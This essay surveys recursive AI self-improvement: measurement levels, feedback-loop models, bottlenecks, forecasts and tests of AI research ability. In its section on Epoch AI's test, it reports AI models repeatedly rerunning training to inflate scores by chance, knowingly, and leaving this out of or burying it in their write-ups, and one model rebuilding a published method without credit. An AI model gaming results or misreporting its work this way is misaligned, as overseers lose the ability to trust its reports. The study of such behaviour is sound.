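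Later projects have opened more of the process to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of all of an agent's descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools during a task. In Hyperagents, the procedure for making changes can itself be changed, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part in the original experiment, has since set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, which it announced in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*.

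This approach may have limits. *Dalek* cites an experiment that used the same amount of computing power either to evolve the software around a model or to let the model do more work on each task, for example by making more attempts. Evolving the software did not consistently produce better results, and its gains carried over poorly to new tasks. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement may also have come from making several attempts at each task, since that was one of the features it added.

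The underlying model also matters a lot. STOP, an earlier program that improved other programs and then itself, got better from round to round with GPT-4 but worse with weaker models. Anthropic reports that models have since come close to a perfect score on SWE-bench. Much of that progress came from training better models, and the model was the one part that the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change.

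### Stages toward the "last AI built by humans"

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a Chinese paper, proposes a way to measure progress toward self-improving AI. Its 35 authors include researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. They hope that AI that directs its own training could reduce the rising cost of developing models. Live Science covered the proposal in *Could AI ever build itself?* (October 2026), and The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the paper's five levels.

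| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
| 3 and 4 | Takes over decisions about what to learn next and how to adapt after release |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself |

The Chinese researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels. About three-quarters are at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, are at Level 5. The levels measure how much of the process an AI controls, not how much the process achieves, so a small program can be at Level 5 even if it achieves very little. Hyperagents, for example, seems to fit the description of Level 5. The Rundown AI notes that nobody has yet worked out how to sustain gains over several generations of models.

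Anthropic defines the stages by how much work AI does. Its timeline runs from chatbots that write short pieces of code, through agents that edit whole files, to today's agents, which can delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", is dated only "20XX". A company whose staff made all the decisions could be far along this timeline and still be low on the Chinese scale. A small experiment that rewrites its own procedure could be high on that scale but early on Anthropic's timeline.

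Even at Level 5, people may still set the objectives, protect the tests from tampering, grant access to computing power and veto releases. A Level 5 system might therefore not meet Anthropic's definition, which requires full autonomy in building a successor.

### Is there a "self"?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Today's agents are many copies of one trained model, working on tasks that a company's staff have chosen. The expert Yang makes a similar point in Der Spiegel (2026). He argues that a truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence. People still decide which part of the code AI should improve, he says, and AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

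Genewein and colleagues reply that "self" describes only the structure of the process, in which AI contributes to making better AI, and that they would be equally happy with "auto-improvement". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the loop can include AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, as long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. The history of the idea supports this reply. Good's machine designed other machines, and Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, still defines the process as one AI creating a better AI, which in turn creates a better one.

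This settles the question about the word, but Salvaggio also has a more practical worry, comparing a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until there is only noise. An AI that learns only from its own output needs an independent test of which output is good. AlphaZero learned only from its own games and did not break down, because the rules determined the result of every game. Few research results can be judged so quickly and clearly, so people still do much of the judging. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that any claim about recursive self-improvement should specify how much people do and at which points.

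Meeting the broad definition is also a poor sign that AGI is near. For decades, engineers have used computers to design faster chips, which then run better design software. Each gain helped produce the next, and would have done so whether or not AGI was near, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A system that passed Clark's test would be far stronger evidence, because building a better AI takes a wide range of skills, but there might be little time left to act by then. An earlier and more useful sign would be each new model taking less time and less human help to build than the last, without a matching increase in computing power.

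## Whether self-improvement would feed on itself

A self-improvement loop can exist and still fade. Suppose AI helps researchers build a better model, a gain of 10 units on some scale of capability. The better model helps them gain another 8 units, the next one 6.4, and so on, with each gain 0.8 times the one before. Each gain leads to the next, but together they add up to only 50 units. If each gain were 1.2 times the one before, the gains would keep growing until something else limited them, such as a shortage of chips.

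| Round | Gain (× 0.8) | Total so far | Gain (× 1.2) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 12 | 22 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 33.6 | 20.7 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 44.6 | 51.6 | 259.6 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 49.4 | 319.5 | 1,866.9 |

The limit of 50 is the sum of a geometric series, 10 / (1 − 0.8). AI can still improve after the loop fades, because people keep having ideas and buying chips.

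The two loops look similar at first. After two rounds the totals are 18 and 22, and nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to be sure of a difference that small. By round ten the difference is obvious, but by then a growing loop may be moving very fast.

### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what puts the multiplier above or below 1. He calls it the recursive reproduction number. Epidemiologists use a similar number for diseases: if each infected person infects 0.8 others on average, ten cases lead to about 50 in all and the outbreak ends. Burtsev's formula is

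*R* = χ*a* / σ

- *a* is the recursive gain, which is how much a small rise in AI's research ability increases the productivity of later research if nothing gets in the way.
- χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing, training and release, and so reaches the next model. It lies between 0 and 1.
- σ (sigma) is how much the same rise in ability reduces research productivity because the easier discoveries are already gone.

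Burtsev measures research ability by how cheaply a system can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, on a logarithmic scale. In his model, the speed of progress is a baseline pace, set by people, money and chips, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as discoveries get harder and by a boost from the AI that existed a short time earlier.

The formula for *R* comes from comparing two identical labs, one of which gets a very small lead. Its better AI raises its research productivity by χ*a* times the lead, but it has also used up some easy discoveries, which lowers its productivity by σ times the lead. The lead grows if χ*a* is larger than σ and shrinks if χ*a* is smaller.

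For instance, suppose the lead is 0.01, *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2. Better AI raises productivity by 1.5% and harder discoveries lower it by 2%, so *R* is 0.75 and the lead fades. If the lab improved its testing and review enough to raise χ to 0.9, better AI would raise productivity by 2.7% and *R* would be 1.35, which is past the threshold even though the AI is no smarter. Conversely, Anthropic's code review backlog lowers χ.

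The formula omits the baseline pace because it speeds up both effects equally. Doubling a lab's budget may speed up its progress, but does not by itself bring the lab closer to self-amplifying improvement. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that *R* is above 1. The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that fades. A slow pace would not rule out a growing loop either, because a loop that has only just passed the threshold looks like ordinary progress.

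Burtsev simulated how different strengths of feedback would change when AGI and superintelligence arrive. The highest values of *R* in the table follow from his formula.

| Recursive gain (*a*) | Highest *R* | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

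These dates are not forecasts. Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys, placed AGI halfway to the limit of what current methods can achieve and superintelligence at 80% of that limit, and chose a wide range of values for *a* because nobody has measured it. The dates are less useful than the pattern in the results. In the model, even feedback far too weak to sustain itself brings AGI forward by more than two years, and stronger feedback shortens the gap between AGI and superintelligence much more than it shortens the wait for AGI.

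A group of labs can also pass the threshold when none of them would alone. Suppose a gain of 10 units at one lab leads to 7 more units there and 4 at a rival, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If the rival's gains spread in the same way, each lab's own multiplier is 0.7, but the multiplier for the pair is 1.1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, labs that shared a lot went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for secretive labs, even though he gave the open labs a slower baseline pace. Someone studying a single company could therefore miss a feedback loop that runs across the industry.

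### The economists' model

Economists who study growth use a similar model, in which research output depends on labour, computing power and how fast ideas get harder to find. In a simple version,

growth of software efficiency = (labour)^α × (computing power for experiments)^(1 − α) / (software efficiency)^β

Software efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. The exponent α is the weight of labour (0.55 in Greenblatt's model), and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

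Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The extra labour makes research 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times faster. If β is 0.4, harder ideas slow research by a factor of 1.32, so it is still about 1.1 times faster overall and the next doubling comes sooner. If β is 0.7, the slowdown is a factor of 1.62 and the next doubling takes longer. Doublings speed up only when α is greater than β, so α/β plays the same role as Burtsev's *R*. Burtsev notes that the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition in July 2026.

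The calculation assumes that AI has replaced human researchers completely. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, highlights Cunningham's point that AI may do research autonomously and still face diminishing returns, so that a lab does best by spending on agents first and then on people. Many models that predict an explosion leave this case out. If people still do part of the work, doubling software efficiency might multiply total research labour by only 1.5. Research would then go 1.25 times as fast, not enough to offset ideas becoming 1.32 times harder, and the loop would fade even with β at 0.4.

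### Diminishing returns

Past progress offers some evidence on whether new ideas get harder to find too quickly for self-improvement to sustain itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, measured by the number of human researchers. It finds that software has probably improved faster. In its model, this means that AI doing the research could overcome diminishing returns, and the first systems to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months on the same chips.

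Suppose the number of researchers doubled while software became four times as efficient. One doubling of labour would have produced two doublings of efficiency, so *R* would be 2. If AI then took over the research, those two doublings of efficiency would supply two doublings of labour, which would produce four more doublings of efficiency.

But labs also bought far more computing power for experiments during those years, which explains some of the progress. If that computing power quadrupled over the same period, Greenblatt's exponents imply that β is about 0.73 and *R* only about 0.76. The same history would then suggest that the loop fades when the supply of chips is fixed. Forethought acknowledges that fixed computing power is a major obstacle. The historical comparison gives some support to the idea of an explosion, but it can't settle the question without an estimate of how much past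 progress came from extra experiments.

### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet makes the best-known case against an explosion in his essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". Field and colleagues place him among critics who argue that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns would stop AI from quickly outgrowing human understanding and control. On this view, a system may keep improving itself, but each improvement makes the next harder, so progress stays gradual.

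Human science supports the objection. For centuries, scientists have used better instruments, computers and statistics to make still better ones, and there are far more scientists than there used to be. Yet scientific progress has not accelerated explosively, because new discoveries have become harder to make.

One reply is that a scientific discovery does not produce more scientists. Raising and training a scientist takes more than twenty years, however good the laboratory equipment is. A more efficient AI model, by contrast, can supply more research labour as soon as a company runs extra copies. The history of science therefore does not show what would happen if discoveries could also increase the supply of researchers.

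In Burtsev's model, Chollet can also be right about an eventual limit without ruling out an explosion. As AI nears the limit of a given approach, σ grows without bound and *R* falls toward zero, so every loop based on that approach eventually fades. But with the strongest feedback Burtsev simulated, AI passes both AGI and superintelligence before the loop fades. A new architecture or training method could then raise the limit and start another period of growth.

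The disagreement is therefore largely about where self-improvement would level off. AlphaZero's self-play did level off, which is consistent with Chollet's argument, but only after it had become better than any human at chess, shogi and Go. Those games have a perfect measure of success, and each practice game took little time or compute. AI research has neither advantage, so self-improvement there could level off at a much lower point relative to human ability.

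### Computing power for experiments

AI can propose and code far more experiments than a company has chips to run. As Tadepalli points out, research needs both people to come up with ideas worth testing and computing power to find out which ones work. In Greenblatt's model, ten times as much labour with the same computing power makes research about 3.5 times faster, and a hundred times as much labour makes it about 12.6 times faster.

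Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that labour can always make up for a lack of chips. If every idea needed an experiment of a fixed size, research would stop speeding up once all the chips were busy, no matter how many AI researchers there were. Computing power was also the constraint mentioned most often in the interviews by Field and colleagues, coming up in 11 of 25. Some of the researchers interviewed saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

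People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. AI could test ideas on small models first, stop unpromising runs early and write code that gets more out of each chip. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment at a given level of capability. These methods do save computing power, but some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers still have to run some experiments at full scale. If the largest models keep growing, those experiments will need more computing power.

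Chips can also limit which systems a company can run, even after researchers know how to build them. Burtsev assumes, for illustration, that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that the supply grows by about 28% a year. In his scenario with weak amplification, better software would make AGI possible after about 13 years. If the supply at that point is eight times what AGI needs, neither AGI nor superintelligence is delayed. If it is twice what AGI needs, superintelligence comes later, and if it is only three-quarters, AGI comes later as well. The numbers are only assumptions, but they show how a shortage of data centres and power stations could delay the systems that a software explosion makes possible.

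### The time that training takes

A new model cannot help build its successor until the company has trained it, tested it and given it to its researchers. Burtsev assumes this cycle takes half a year. In his model, a lead can grow by at most a factor of *R* per cycle, however fast the research becomes. If *R* is 1.2, the lead can grow by at most a factor of 1.44 a year. With a three-month cycle, the maximum would be about 2.1.

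Slow training therefore limits the speed of an explosion without preventing one. Companies can also shorten the cycle by giving a model to their own researchers before releasing it to the public, and a better coding tool can help immediately, without new training. But gains that require training a new model from scratch still have to wait.

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considers all three obstacles (diminishing returns, expensive experiments and the need to retrain models) and concludes that none is decisive and that there is "a real possibility" of a period of dramatically faster progress. This is a reasonable conclusion from arguments alone, since each obstacle depends on a quantity that nobody has measured well. But the obstacles can combine, and a loop that might continue despite either fairly fast diminishing returns or a moderate shortage of chips might stop if it faced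 both.

### What METR found about bottlenecks

METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. Employees also described early signs of more autonomous AI work in some parts of model training, Brinsa notes, but METR described AI mainly as helping people with their research.

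Anthropic removed the details of bottlenecks from the public report, so outsiders cannot see how close METR thought any of them was to slowing the company. METR also did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

A year without an obvious bottleneck doesn't show that each gain leads to a larger one. METR's published estimates cover how fast Anthropic's models improve and how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Estimating *R* also requires knowing how much each improvement raises later research productivity and how quickly discoveries are getting harder. A loop with a multiplier of 0.9 could run for a year without hitting an obvious bottleneck, especially while Anthropic was adding chips and staff.

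METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck is still some evidence that AGI is near, because a severe shortage of chips or ideas would have been good evidence against an explosion in the near future. If METR would have found this in 80% of worlds where AGI is near and 50% of worlds where it is not, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, which would raise a 20% estimate to 29%. Multiplying this ratio by the full ratio of 3 for acceleration would count some of the evidence twice, because a company whose progress has just doubled is unlikely to be facing a severe bottleneck.

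### How AI researchers see it

In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers and asked them whether AI would automate AI research and whether an intelligence explosion would follow. They had invited 182 people. They found seven of the participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

| Affiliation | Participants |
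|---|---|
| Academia | 9 |
| Leading AI companies | 7 |
| Formerly at leading AI companies | 4 |
| Other companies | 3 |
| Nonprofits | 2 |

Most of the researchers interviewed thought AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and only two clearly dismissed the idea. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole research projects. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so many who thought self-improvement was possible doubted that it would amplify itself.

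They also disagreed about how hard it would be to reach that point. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Each group had an explanation for the other's view. A former employee of a leading company said people inside had repeatedly seen objections to further progress proved wrong. Another participant said academics risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" if they raise the subject. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have a reason to exaggerate when they need money from investors. Company researchers have both close experience and a financial interest, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their confidence.

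The sample is small and not random, and Field alone worked out the themes in the transcripts. The interviews also took place just before Anthropic's progress sped up. The interviews are a better guide to why researchers disagree than to how many now hold each view. One researcher at a leading company rejected the idea that self-improvement would begin on a particular day, because the process seemed "much more gradual". This fits Burtsev's model, in which nothing dramatic happens when *R* passes 1.

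### Forecasts of full self-improvement

Jack Clark estimates a 60% chance that by the end of 2028, AI will be able to build its own successor without human help. His forecast does not cover how much better each successor would be.

Cotra goes further, arguing that better models will increase the uplift AI gives researchers, which will produce still better models sooner. She estimates that the uplift for Anthropic's researchers is already roughly tenfold, and writes that if this continues, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". But by her own calculation, the uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, and it would have to grow considerably faster than that to produce superintelligence within a year.

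The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. As Field and colleagues summarise it, AI goes from roughly AGI to superintelligence during 2027 in three stages:

1. AI carries out research tasks under the direction of human researchers.
2. AI pursues open-ended research programmes on its own, using thousands of chips and the internet.
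3. AI learns to improve itself, and goes far beyond human ability faster than people can follow.

A key assumption behind the scenario, according to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, is that very strong coding agents will become research agents that understand experiments better. If they do not, progress could stop at the first stage, where AI does most of the coding and people still choose what to try.

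By the summer of 2026, the scenario's forecasters had moved their dates later. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without any AI.

METR's assessment changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate from it that AI had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times faster, which is five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of this below 4%. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to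 automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in AI's skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the exponential rise in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
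| A simple model by Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
| Their own model, using only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but the methods are not independent. Each relies on METR's estimate of acceleration, Anthropic's figures about its own research, or both, so an error in that evidence would shift several dates at once. The earliest date comes from a model that had just failed badly, and Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why. When they also required the model to match their estimate of a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, it gave a later date.

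The straight-line method gives a date in 2027 by assuming only that the recent pace continues, so it doesn't depend on self-amplifying improvement. Someone who thinks *R* is below 1 could therefore accept the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher and reject the forecast of superintelligence soon afterwards. Davidson's model does depend on self-amplifying improvement, because it assumes that better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips.

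The method based on uplift per index point comes closest to measuring what matters for amplification. Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional point has recently increased researchers' uplift by a larger factor than the previous point did. In Burtsev's terms, this suggests that χ*a* is rising. Whether *R* is above 1 also depends on σ, and the method does not measure how fast discoveries are getting harder.

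Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind within three months, partly after seeing how quickly AI improved at tasks whose answers are easy to check. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. It also covers the many people who remain sceptical.

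Most experts surveyed before METR's assessment gave much later dates than these. Burtsev cites a panel of 205 experts whose median date for AGI was 2050, with a quarter of the answers before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Forecasters who follow the leading companies closely have seen newer and more detailed evidence than that panel had. But they also tend to read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

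A forecasting question from before the acceleration can be used to check some of these claims. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked whether AI would advance as much in any two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods. This would require triple the earlier pace, so doubling it would not be enough. If the pace did triple without a matching increase in chips, it would be much harder to argue that the self-improvement loop was already fading.

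## Whether AI can choose and judge research

An AI that builds its own successor has to decide what to try and recognise whether it worked. As Zitong Yang pointed out in Der Spiegel, people still do both jobs. Both take research judgement, the skill of choosing which problems to work on, which experiments to run and which results to trust.

OpenAI divides the work in the same way. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but for now people set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. At the end of November, the *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a similar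 division of work at AI companies in general.

OpenAI's researchers used agents for more and more of their work between January and August 2026, but seldom for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This may be because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves, and only experiments can settle which.

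### Fixed goals

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

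Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how much room for improvement the original code left, so real training runs will not go 52 times faster. The comparison between models and people is more reliable, because they all start from the same code.

Claude needed little judgement for this, since every idea could be tested quickly with a clock and a set of checks. When testing is quick, trying more ideas can make up for weaker judgement. Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an AI's does. If the researcher has time to try five ideas and the AI tries a hundred, then on average the researcher finds one improvement and the AI finds two.

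Agents do well at many research tasks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long tasks that required agents to improve a model, an algorithm or a computing system. The agents found practical directions and built working solutions, but overall they worked "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers".

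The Decoder reports an example with a looser goal, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves. OpenAI said Sol's work saved its researchers several weeks. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention Sol's contribution, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much Sol decided for itself.

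### Choosing the next step

Much of a researcher's day consists of small decisions about what to try next. To test how well Claude makes them, Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

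Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so a model could often make a better choice without having better judgment overall. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models beat it only about 20% of the time.

Selection alone could produce a gap this wide. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally skilled, and the quality of each one's suggestions varies at random. The model would then win 75% of the time in the half of moments when the researcher does worse than usual, and 25% of the time in the other half. Claude's rates of 64% and 20% are both lower, which suggests that it chose somewhat worse than the researchers overall. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these rates would win about 42% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if researchers chose poorly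 at over two-thirds of their decisions.

This is a rough calculation, because neither sample is random and both leave out decisions that weren't clearly good or bad. The judge also had hindsight, so a sensible step could lose because of bad luck. But the 20% result rules out a judge that always prefers Claude.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more reliable as a sign of progress than either percentage is as a measure of skill, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Claude probably improved, but it is hard to say by how much.

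### Whole research projects

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents ran a whole AI safety project. The problem was, roughly, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measures how much of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would close half of the gap.

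Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which shared their findings as they worked, recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since two people working 40 hours each would have spent only a tenth as many hours. The agents designed every experiment themselves and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 per hour of their work.

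People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. Kirgis and colleagues class the project with verifiable tasks because a program scored the results. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. One likely reason is that agents trying hundreds of variations against one score will find some that work only on the models and data in the test. A researcher with good judgement would worry about this early on.

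*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder problem set by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, using 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

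Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and after equal training time it achieved only 15%. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also misrepresented their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. A useless method that scores anywhere from 48 to 52 depending on luck can look like an improvement if someone runs it ten times and reports only the best run. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing it "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would have to check all such work carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating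 it.

Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. So coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

This test covers only one invention, and the human standard was very high. Researchers publish the ideas that work, so SDPO is a success picked from many attempts by many teams. An ordinary team with the same chips might also have failed to invent anything as good. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

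Kirgis and colleagues left the most to the AI. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional chip time and full internet access to write its own paper. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

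The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own, but then tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

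The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In this case AI could judge that the research was poor, but it could not use that judgment to plan something better.

The study includes only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models.

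Anonymous peer review would avoid the graders' bias, but it is less reliable. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that does everything from choosing an idea to writing the paper, and reports that one of its papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, and the developers had entered three papers, of which one passed. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

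| Project | Who or what judged it | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising a stronger model | A program | Two researchers, about a week | 97% of the gap, against 23% |
| Inventing a training method | A program, then researchers | A published method | 15% of its gain, and no gain |
| Answering two open questions | The original authors | Papers for a top conference | 2/6 and 1/6 |

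The agents' one success had both an automatic score and the lowest human standard. Epoch AI's test also had an automatic score, so automatic scoring alone does not guarantee success.

### METR's time horizon

METR tries to measure progress across many tasks on one scale. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

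chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. Because the people METR times are new to each project, the horizon does not mean that an agent can do any two hours of an experienced employee's work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all have clear criteria that a program can check.

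| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No reliable estimate |

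This growth has surprised even METR's staff. In early 2026, the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 around then, and a month later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at that time. For example, the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR identified and treated certain runs (METR, 2026). R&D World reports that discarding those runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end.

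In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The horizon has been doubling about every four months, or growing about eightfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold a year at the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months. The estimates for the best models are still highly uncertain.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats the human times, for example by allowing for people's failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, that would shift the date when models reach any given horizon by only about five months.

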